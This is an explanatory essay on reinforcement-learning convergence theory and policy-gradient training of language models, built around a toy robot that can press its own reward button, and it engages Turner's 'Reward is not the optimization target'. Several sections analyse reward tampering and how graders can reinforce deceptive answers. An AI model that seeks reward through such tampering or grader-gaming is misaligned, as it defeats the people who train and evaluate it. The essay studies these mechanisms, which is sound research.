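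The method always works because T is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together. If T updates two tables Q and Q′, the rewards are the same in both and cancel out. What remains is γ times a difference between two maxima, and this can't exceed the largest difference between the entries:

$$\max_{s,a}\left|TQ-TQ'\right|\le\gamma\,\max_{s,a}\left|Q-Q'\right|$$

T leaves only the table of true optimal values unchanged. When γ is 0.9, each sweep therefore reduces the largest error by at least 10 per cent, and 44 sweeps reduce it to under 1 per cent of its starting size. Without discounting, this argument would not guarantee that the error shrinks.

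Value iteration requires no exploration because it takes no actions. But it does need the reward and the transition probabilities for every action in every state, so someone would have to give the robot this information about the wire.

### Q-learning

Q-learning replaces the known probabilities with experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves one entry part of the way towards a new target:

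$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Watkins and Dayan (1992) prove in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition.

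The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each step of experience goes on a card that records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The cards are stacked in order of time, and the bottom card holds the initial estimates. A player who chooses an action in some state looks down the stack for the latest card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player looks for an older matching card. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial estimate and stops.

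The entries in the Q-learning table are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment, and so do its optimal values. By the Markov property, all cards for the same state and action are samples from the same distribution. Discounting limits how many moves matter, so a game that starts high in the stack depends little on the oldest cards.

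The learning rates must add up to infinity so that the initial estimates lose their influence. Suppose the robot considers only the next reward (γ = 0), values trash correctly at 0.5, and values a working button at 0. If its learning rates for the button are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, its estimate for the button after n presses is n/(2n + 2). This never reaches 0.5, so the robot never comes to prefer the button.

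The condition on the squares makes chance variation average out. Suppose each press of the button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the robot's estimate of the button's value keeps fluctuating around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The estimate will repeatedly fall below 0.5, and the robot will then go back to the trash.

### Seven presses

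With a reliable button, a constant rate does no harm, and it makes the calculation simple. Suppose again that γ is 0, that the robot values trash at 0.5 and the button at 0, and that its learning rate is 0.1. It chooses only between these two actions, and takes a random one 10 per cent of the time. After n presses, its estimate for the button is

$$Q_n=1-0.9^n$$

The first seven values are 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.52. The seventh press therefore makes the button the preferred action. Half of the random actions are presses, so the robot presses once every 20 steps on average and takes about 140 steps to make seven presses. From then on, it presses on 95 per cent of its steps.

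The robot still switches under small changes to the setting, but the number of steps varies. If the robot can also do nothing, random presses are rarer and the switch takes about 210 steps. If γ is 0.9, the target for a press starts at only 0.55 because the robot expects to return to the trash afterwards, so the switch takes 23 presses and about 460 steps. Without random actions, however, the robot never switches.

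Unlike AIXI, the robot has no beliefs about a wire, so it cannot decide that a test is not worth making. It presses by accident, and the update rule then adjusts its estimate of the value of pressing according to the reward it receives.

### SARSA and fading exploration

The Q-learning theorem concerns the table and does not specify how the agent behaves while the table converges. The table would converge even if the robot acted at random forever. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour. Its target uses Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next, instead of the maximum over all actions.

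Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) prove in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that both the table and the behaviour become optimal if exploration fades but never stops. The agent must take each action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, and its probability of taking an action other than the one with the highest estimate must go to zero. The conditions on the table and the learning rates are the same as for Q-learning.

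The proof treats the SARSA update as a Q-learning update plus an error term, which is γ times the difference between the value of the next action and the value of the best one. As exploration fades, this term goes to zero, and convergence follows from the contraction property of the Q-learning update. An agent can meet both requirements by acting at random with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. These probabilities go to zero, so exploration fades, but their sum is infinite, so the agent keeps trying every action.

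But it recurs very slowly. Even with c close to 1, the expected number of random presses takes about 675,000 steps to reach seven, compared with 140 steps under constant exploration.

If exploration continues at a constant rate, SARSA converges to the best policy among those that explore at that rate, which may not be the optimal policy. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action is better for an agent that never explores (75.8 against 74.9, as plain discounted sums). The other is better for an agent that acts at random half the time (58.8 against 58.6), because the first action leads to a state where a random action can lose a lot of reward. They also point out that the learning rate still has to fade, so in the long run the agent keeps exploring but no longer learns from what it finds.

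They assume throughout that the agent can get from every state to every other. This rules out traps.

### Q-learning without the Markov property

If the wire is hidden, the camera image is not a Markov state. Using the whole history as the state, as AIXI does, makes the exploration condition impossible to satisfy, because tabular learning requires states that recur and no history occurs twice.

Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, show that Q-learning can converge under a weaker condition than the Markov property. Their agent sorts histories into finitely many states, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values if all histories in the same state have the same optimal value for each action. Transitions between states may still depend on the entire history. Majeed and Hutter also assume the usual conditions on rewards and learning rates,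 and that every state stays reachable under any policy.

Suppose a lamp in the robot's room flickers in a pattern that depends on every earlier press but does not affect reward. The images are then not Markov, because the current image is not enough to predict the next one. The theorem still applies, because the value of each action does not depend on the lamp. In the proof, each history gives a different update rule, but all the rules are contractions towards the same table.

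The condition is also necessary. A robot can receive the same camera image just after seeing a press succeed as just after seeing one fail, yet pressing has a different value in each case. A table with one entry for that image cannot hold both values, so the hidden wire remains a problem for a robot without memory.

Majeed and Hutter tested the theorem on a task in which the environment accepts a correct input with a probability that depends on the share of inputs accepted so far. No finite number of hidden states can describe this task, yet Q-learning found the right values. They had designed the rewards to cancel the effect of the history exactly, which is unlikely to happen in natural tasks. A later paper, *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023), gives conditions for convergence to some limit in a wider range of environments.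 It also cites a result for agents whose state is a fixed window of recent observations. The limit for these agents is nearly optimal if old information about the hidden state loses relevance quickly enough.

### When a function replaces the table

A table cannot hold an entry for every possible camera image, so practical systems calculate values with a function that has adjustable weights, usually a neural network. Changing a weight to correct one estimate also changes others, so the contraction argument fails. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. Majeed and Hutter cite a well-known example of divergence published by Leemon Baird in 1995.

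A single weight is enough to produce the problem. Suppose the robot estimates the value of an image as w times the number of pieces of trash in view. One image shows one piece and another shows two, each leads to the other, and neither ever brings a reward. The true values are both 0, and w = 0 represents them perfectly. The usual update for such a function is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,x\left(\gamma\,w\,x'-w\,x\right)$$

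where x and x′ are the numbers of pieces in the current and next images. Let w start at 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. At the first image, the estimate is 1 and the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so w rises to 1.08. But this also raises the estimate for the second image and with it the next target. If the robot keeps learning from recorded steps that start at the first image, w grows by 8 per cent each time and reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth. Fading rates don't help either if they add up to infinity, as the theorem for tables requires.

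The robot's own experience would alternate between the images. At the second image, the estimate is 2w and the target is 0.9w, so the update multiplies w by 0.78. A full round multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.78, or about 0.84, so w converges to the correct value of 0. Whether w converges depends on the mix of data. It still converges with three updates at the first image for every one at the second, but diverges with four.

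Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in the 1990s that this kind of learning converges for any linear function with non-redundant features, provided that the agent follows a fixed policy and learns from states in proportion to how often that policy visits them in the long run. The next states then have the same distribution as the current ones, so moving one step ahead doesn't change the average squared value. Discounting shrinks the differences between estimates, and fitting a linear function doesn't enlarge them. In the recorded data, by contrast, every step goes from a state with value w to one with value 2w, and a discount of 0.9 doesn't offset the doubling.

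This theorem is about estimating the value of a fixed policy. When the policy improves along with the estimates, the proportions shift and the proof no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, whose estimates are not linear in their weights. Singh and colleagues mention Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's work as one reason to study agents that learn from their own behaviour, but prove their own theorems only for tables.

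### Policy gradient with exact gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the version that theorists have studied most, the policy has a number θ(s, a), called a logit, for every state and action, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. This is a *softmax* policy. The gradient of its value is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,\pi(a\,|\,s)\,A(s,a)$$

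where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average there.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proves that repeated small steps along this gradient lead to the optimal policy. This needs proof because the value is not a concave function of the logits, and gradient ascent on a non-concave function can end at a lower peak or on a plateau. The theorem requires training to start in every state with some positive probability, since otherwise d(s) could be 0 and the logits for that state would not change. The steps must also be small enough that each one increases the value. According to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8 is sufficient, which is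 0.000125 at γ = 0.9.

The strongest condition is an exact gradient. Its formula includes the advantage of every action, including actions the agent has never taken. A robot with an exact gradient becomes more likely to press the button without ever having pressed it, because computing that gradient requires knowing what reward pressing would bring. Practical methods estimate the gradient from sampled actions and lack this information.

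The gradient also has the action's own probability as a factor, so rare actions become more likely very slowly. For the robot with two actions, γ = 0 and a step size of 0.4, the probability of pressing takes about 270 updates to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. It takes about 2,500 updates if it starts at 0.1 per cent, and about 2.5 million if it starts at one in a million.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derive a convergence rate from this observation. For a single state, the shortfall after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If K actions start equally likely, the shortfall is at most 5K²/t.

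With three or more actions, the probability of the best one can fall even though the average reward rises at every step. In one example, the actions pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The first two actions are both much better than average, but the second is five times as likely, so the first update raises its logit more than four times as much. As the policy moves towards the second-best action, the best one catches up slowly because its probability is small and its reward is now only slightly above average. Swapping the first two probabilities makes the policy converge quickly.

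In an environment with many states, such delays can multiply. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a chain of states in which each key state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time that the key state two places earlier took. If the first takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion, ignoring constants. No state has more than three actions, all actions start out equally likely, training starts equally often in every state, and the gradients are exact. For discount factors above 0.96 and a large enough number of states |S|, the number of updates is at least

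$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where η is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that Li and colleagues do not work out.

This many updates are needed to reduce the average shortfall to 0.07 in unscaled discounted sums. When returns are rescaled by 1 − γ, that shortfall is less than 0.003, so the result does not rule out quick progress to a fairly good policy. It also concerns a specially built worst case. But it does show that an algorithm can be guaranteed to converge to the optimum and still not get there in any realistic time.

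Several changes to the algorithm avoid the slowdown. Penalising probabilities close to zero reduces the number of updates to a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The natural policy gradient removes the action's own probability from the update, and its bound on the number of updates doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO, which builds on the natural gradient, works better in practice than the plain policy gradient.

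### Guarantees for language-model training

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend this theory to reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model. Such a model already favours some responses over others, and developers rely on it to produce good ones reasonably often from the beginning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues measure this by *coverage*, the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a response with the highest possible reward. A model that succeeds once in six attempts on every prompt has a coverage of 6, and lower is better.

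REINFORCE can provably ruin good coverage, even with exact gradients. In one example, the base model has a coverage of at most 6, but to come within ε of the highest reward, training must pass through a stage where coverage worsens to a value exponential in 1/√ε. The number of updates needed grows with that value. Average reward rises throughout, while the best responses almost disappear. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit the optimal policy is too weak to preserve the best responses during training.

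The remedy is to update the reference model. Each round of training improves the model a little under a strong penalty for moving away from the current reference, then makes the result the new reference. Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets, and methods like those used to train the Kimi models, converge with numbers of samples and updates that depend on the base model's coverage.

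These proofs assume that the model gives one complete response to each prompt and receives a fixed, bounded reward for it. They also assume a softmax policy that is linear in the pretrained network's features, which stay frozen during training. Real training usually changes the features, and agents that use tools act over many steps. For policy classes that cannot represent every policy, including neural networks in general, Agarwal and colleagues say the most one can hope for is to match the best policy in the class. Their bounds for such classes depend on how well the network can fit the values and how closely the states in training match those the best policy visits.

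Coverage replaces the requirement to try everything infinitely often and is far easier to satisfy. However, "best" here means highest-scoring, so a wrong answer that gets full marks from the grader counts as optimal along with the correct ones. If only a deceptive answer gets full marks and the base model produces it once in a million attempts, coverage is a million and the guarantee is correspondingly weak.

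### Turner's objection

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that convergence theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit". If their conditions held, he says, a learning algorithm could force the agent using it to become a drug addict. An extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would raise the value of the states next to it, then of the states next to those, until the agent set off to get it. Turner says real agents don't meet the conditions, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. A sensible agent won't explore this way, so it won't try tampering with its reward either.

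He is right about an agent with a single life. In the room with the fatal button, a robot with a 5 per cent chance of pressing the button at each step has less than one chance in a thousand of avoiding it for 140 steps. The assumption that every state stays reachable is false in such a room, and an agent that keeps trying every action eventually falls into any trap it can still reach.

However, his illustration is value iteration, which calculates the value of the drug from a known model without trying it. The need to try everything comes from Q-learning and SARSA. A planner with an accurate model of its reward channel could find out without dangerous experiments that tampering increases its reward, so the objection has less force against agents that plan.

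The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. Seven presses were enough to change the robot's preference, and if its initial estimate for the button had been 1 instead of 0, it would have pressed at once without any random actions. Singh and colleagues list successful systems that always took the action with the highest estimate, with no explicit exploration, including an elevator controller and a backgammon program they call the finest in the world. In backgammon, the dice probably provided some of the variety. But Watkins and Dayan remark that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under weaker conditions than theirs. An agent can do well without trying everything, but then its success depends on the particular environment.

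Simulators weaken the objection further. Watkins and Dayan note that the state in which one step of experience ends need not be the state in which the next begins. A simulated robot can therefore destroy itself and start again a million times, and each failure lowers the value of the action that caused it. Language-model training likewise returns to a fresh prompt after each response or task. Wide exploration is routine for agents trained this way.

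Resets only help with options that exist in the simulator. If the simulated room has no button, no amount of exploration will teach the robot to press one, and convergence in that room implies nothing about a real room that has one. Whether an agent learns to tamper therefore depends on whether training offers opportunities to do so and whether the agent stumbles on them often enough. Turner accepts that an agent which hits the button early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button away until the agent can understand what pressing it does. The advice is sound because the mechanism behind the theorems works after a handful of presses, which also means that "even in spirit" is too strong.

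### Behaviour and aims

Suppose the robot has converged in the wired room with γ = 0, and its table holds 1 for the button and 0.5 for trash. Someone then cuts the wire while the robot's camera is pointing at it. The table has only one state, so seeing this does not change the table, and the robot presses the button again. If it is still learning, at a rate of 0.1, the button's estimate falls to 0.48 after seven unrewarded presses and the robot goes back to the trash. If training has ended, it keeps pressing the button. Its policy was reward-optimal in the room where it learned, but the robot does not aim at reward.

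The result is different if the state records whether the wire is connected and training covers both cases. The converged table then gives pressing the higher value when there is a wire and collecting trash the higher value when there is none. The robot has no concept of reward, only two pairs of numbers, but it responds to the wiring as an agent that aims at reward would. If the table also covers choices between reward without the task and the task without reward, the robot can satisfy Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. For a table, convergence therefore produces reward-seeking choices, but only in the situations that training covered.

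A table still holds its initial estimates for any situation that never came up. A neural network's output in such a situation depends on what it learned elsewhere, and none of these theorems determines that output.

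## What a reward does in a policy-gradient update

Convergence theorems concern the end point of training, while Turner's argument that trained systems don't aim at reward starts from the change a single reward makes to a network. In policy gradient methods, which developers use for most reinforcement learning on language models, the reward for an action multiplies a change to the network's weights. The network need not receive the reward as an input or predict it.

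### The REINFORCE update

Suppose an agent takes one action a and gets a reward r(a). Its expected reward J is the sum of π(a) r(a) over all actions, where the probabilities π(a) depend on the weights θ. To raise J, training moves the weights along the gradient, written ∇:

$$\nabla J=\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The second step uses the fact that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. It turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy itself takes, so the learner can estimate the gradient without knowing what the other actions would have earned. It samples an action, observes the reward, and changes the weights by

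$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. The reward determines how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite one if r − b is negative. Here b is a *baseline*. If it is zero, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate α for that one action.

Williams (1992) named this family of algorithms REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that if all weights share one learning rate α, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward, though a single update can point in the opposite direction.

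### Pressing once in a hundred episodes

Suppose the robot has a working button and chooses once per episode between pressing it for a reward of 1 and collecting trash for a reward of 0.5. A single logit θ determines the probability p of pressing. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, pressing changes the logit by 1 × (1 − p), and collecting trash changes it by −0.5 × p.

At p = 0.01, a press raises the logit by 0.99 and collecting trash lowers it by 0.005. The average is

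$$0.01\times 0.99-0.99\times 0.005=+0.00495$$

Training therefore makes pressing more likely on average, even though 99 per cent of single updates make it less likely. The robot has about a 44 per cent chance of going 100 episodes without a press, in which case p falls to about 0.0067.

A baseline changes the individual updates but not their average, as long as it doesn't depend on the action taken. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant.

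| Baseline | Change after a press (1% of episodes) | Change after collecting trash (99%) | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.99 | −0.005 | +0.00495 |
| 0.5 | +0.495 | 0 | +0.00495 |
| 0.505, the average reward | +0.49005 | +0.00005 | +0.00495 |

With the average reward as the baseline, even collecting trash makes pressing slightly more likely, because 0.5 is below average. But the learner has to estimate this average from experience. A robot that has never pressed has only earned 0.5, so its estimate is 0.5 and its updates are zero. Williams suggests using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. He notes that his theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, although researchers generally believed that comparing rewards with such an average improves performance.

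If p is one in a million, the probability that 1,000 episodes contain no press is 0.999. An exact gradient would still raise the logit by about half a millionth at every update. The sampled update can only lower the logit or leave it unchanged until a press occurs, which takes a million episodes on average. The Q-learning robot found the button within a few hundred steps because its algorithm forced it to act at random. A policy-gradient learner normally explores only through the randomness of its own policy.

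When an episode has many steps and one reward at the end, REINFORCE multiplies the sum of the gradients for all the steps by that reward. If the robot hums, turns left and then puts trash away, the reward makes all three more likely. Humming has no effect on the reward, so the updates to it average out to zero over many episodes. But a particular training run can still leave the robot with a habit of humming. A language model's response can contain thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and a single reward for the whole response multiplies the gradient for every token equally.

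### Clipping and group comparison

PPO uses each batch of experience for several updates. After the first of them, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and repeated updates on the same few samples could change it drastically. An earlier method, TRPO, prevented this by solving a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient. PPO changes the objective instead. Let ρ be the probability of the sampled action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it, and let A be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

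$$\min\left[\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε set to 0.2, a common choice, the objective for an action that did better than expected stops rising once the action has become 20 per cent more likely, and the gradient from that sample disappears. If the action did worse than expected, the gradient disappears once the action is 20 per cent less likely. The minimum matters when the ratio has moved the wrong way, for instance when a good action has become less likely. The unclipped term is then smaller, so its gradient still corrects the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

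Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set limit, but does not strictly prevent it. If it did hold every rise to 20 per cent per batch, an action with a probability of one in a million would need 72 batches to reach one half, and each batch would have to contain the action.

GRPO, which developers often use to train language models on mathematics and code, gets its baseline from a group of G responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

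$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which a verifier compares the final answer with a known solution and gives one reward for a correct answer and a lower one for anything else. If every response in the group is wrong, or every one is right, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

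Suppose the robot learns from groups of 16 episodes at p = 0.01. About 85 per cent of groups contain no press, so they leave the policy unchanged. In a group with one press, the episode with the press has an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.26. These figures would be the same if pressing earned 0.51 instead of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference in reward. A grader error that gives a bad answer a slightly higher score can therefore influence such a group as much as a large error.

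### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often add a charge for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions of the trained policy π, where π₀ is the reference. With a penalty weight β, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

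and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Korbak and Perez (2022) take this view of language-model training in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that maximising reward without a penalty would reduce a language model to a degenerate distribution, and conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

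If the reference policy presses the button once in a million episodes and β is 0.05, the advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of pressing by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The optimal policy therefore presses the button in only about 2 per cent of episodes. Further training or exploration would not change this, because that policy already has the highest possible score on the penalised objective. Lowering β to 0.03 raises the optimal rate of pressing to about 95 per cent.

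The robot may fail to learn to press for two separate reasons. It may never sample a press, and if the penalty were strong enough, even a learner with perfect information would rarely press.

### Turner's positive thesis

Turner thinks reward works as a reinforcement schedule that builds certain ways of acting into the network, and he proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his view, *Reward is not the optimization target* corrects two mistakes: people expect trained agents to value their reward signal, and they treat reward as a statement of how good an outcome is.

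Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of these thoughts are about pizza, shops and friends. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetitions could produce someone who cares about reward itself. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default. He asks why an agent in a blue room, early in training, should think about what leads to reward any more than about what makes the walls blue.

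The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The formula supports this correction, because the factor ∇log π(a) measures how much changing each weight could raise the probability of the action. Changing a weight can have a large effect on this probability even if the weight contributed little to the original choice.

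The formula also supports Turner's point that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that accompanies it, since two rules that produce the same actions throughout training earn the same rewards. Which rule the network learns depends on what it already contains and what it can easily learn. Turner suggests that a network changes most easily along the lines of its existing concepts, just as a person who already runs from wolves can learn to run from large furry animals after one frightening encounter with a bear.

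Turner's comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something does not always produce agents that aim at it, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Natural selection could not favour ancestors who reasoned about genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. A pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders, so behaviour based on those concepts may already occur in its samples. Turner writes that he had not yet analysed how pretraining affects the argument.

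His second claim, that reward does not express how good an outcome is, fits GRPO well, since a reward of 0.51 can have the same effect there as a reward of 1. It fits plain REINFORCE less well, because Williams's theorem shows that the average update increases expected reward, and reward then serves as a measure of how good outcomes are. Both descriptions follow from the same equation, since the reward that multiplies each update also determines where many updates tend to lead.

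These equations apply to model-free policy gradients. Turner had written that the essay's main lessons probably carried over to other algorithms, but in 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy gradients.

### Replies to the thesis

Critics with experience in deep reinforcement learning replied that the idea of reward as a multiplier was already familiar. In about 2016, one had heard REINFORCE described as giving more weight to rewarded trajectories, and later taught it that way. On this account, people had other reasons to expect reward maximisers. Ideal agents are easier to reason about, and the most admired systems of the mid-2010s, such as AlphaGo, did search for actions with a high estimated value.

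More importantly, the update does not rule out learning to aim at reward. REINFORCE strengthens whatever made the rewarded action likely, and this could be a rule about reward. A simple update need not produce only simple habits, just as training a network to predict the next word need not limit it to repeating its training text. Networks trained on many tasks can learn to test the button before deciding what to do, and a policy gradient could in principle teach them this.

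Suppose the robot already contains two rules and follows one of them in each episode. The trash rule always collects trash. The reward rule presses the button if there is a wire and collects trash if there isn't. Let p be the probability that the robot follows the reward rule. In rooms without a wire, both rules earn 0.5, so on average the updates do not favour either. In wired rooms, the reward rule earns 0.5 more. If a fifth of the training rooms are wired, the average change to the logit of p is

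$$0.2\times 0.5\times p\,(1-p)=0.1\,p\,(1-p)$$

If none of the rooms are wired, the average change is zero, and Turner is right that selection does not favour the reward rule. If some are wired, selection favours the rule, and does so more strongly the more often pursuing reward differs from doing the task. The agent must also already be using the rule, because the change is tiny when p is tiny. This agrees with Turner's remark that the most direct way to become a reward optimiser is to have already made decisions for the sake of reward.

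He also considers the counterargument that if an agent trains on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, every task can strengthen a rule about reward, but only mazes can strengthen a rule about mazes. He replies that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. The equations support his reply for tasks where pursuing reward and doing the rewarded activity always require the same actions, so the outcome depends on how often training includes tasks where they require different actions.

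### How far language-model training reaches

If reward can only strengthen what the model samples, training should mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A trained model should do much better than its base model on the first attempt, but the base model should catch up as k grows.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found this pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On a single attempt, the base model solved 10.3 per cent of the problems and the trained model solved 19.8 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 61.6 per cent and the trained model 61.4 per cent. The trained model's answers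 were also less varied. Sixteen responses from the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model.

The same team measured which of the trained model's token choices produced the gain. The base model wrote each response, but the team substituted the trained model's top-ranked next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement in first-attempt accuracy. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent, but automatically inserting "Wait", another word the trained model often uses, roughly halved the base model's accuracy. Most of the useful substitutions were ordinary content words.

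This does not mean that training only sharpened the base model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues tried sharpening them directly, by sampling in a way that strongly favours responses to which the base model already gives high probability, and found no consistent gain on the examination problems. Changing a few tokens can also redirect the rest of a response. The combined system wrote responses nearly twice as long as the base model's, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The trained model had therefore learned choices that were more useful than its own results at large k suggest. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments don't establish whether training created lines of reasoning that the base model could never have produced.

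*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limit to a lack of correct samples. The model never earns a reward on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning, so training needs some outside structure before reward can help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, by improving simple skills until the model can combine them into reasoning that the base model lacked.

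The two views can be reconciled. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each of them right 10 per cent of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 59 per cent of the time. Training has then made the complete solution common by raising the probability of steps the base model could already take.

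### Training with no reward at all

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests this kind of transfer on a task with no initial reward. A small language model receives a list of connections that form a star and has to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the right path in training, so it learned nothing from a version of GRPO. It also learned nothing from three methods that earlier researchers had designed to give more informative feedback or more varied attempts.

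Two of these methods reward intermediate steps according to how much they improve the chance of success. If every attempt fails from every intermediate position, no step improves that chance, so these rewards are zero too. Using a stronger model to judge the steps produced non-zero rewards, but the learner's responses often degenerated into repeated characters. All four methods worked on a star graph with three branches of three nodes, where the learner started with a success rate of about 20 per cent.

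Mixing in an equal number of stars with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easy examples mattered. After training with two-branch stars, the model tended to explore only two branches of the large star, and stars with very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching. Prakash and Buvanesh showed that a model can learn a task on which its success rate starts at zero if training includes suitable easier tasks, but they used one small model and one artificial task, so it is unclear how often such transfer happens. A model could also learn unwanted behaviour this way. For example, a robot that never finds a well-hidden button might learn to look for it by training in rooms where the buttons are easy to find.

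### Training with random rewards

Some models improve even when a coin toss determines their reward. In plain REINFORCE, such a reward produces an average update of zero, because it does not depend on the action. Individual updates still change the weights at random, so any systematic improvement must come from other features of the algorithm or from how the model responds to these random changes.

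*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses three earlier explanations. Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping favours behaviour that is already likely. An action with a probability of 0.9 cannot become 20 per cent more likely, so the upper limit never applies to it, whereas an action with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Chen and colleagues disputed this and argued that random rewards harm accurate models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. Yan and colleagues suspected that the models had already seen the test problems.

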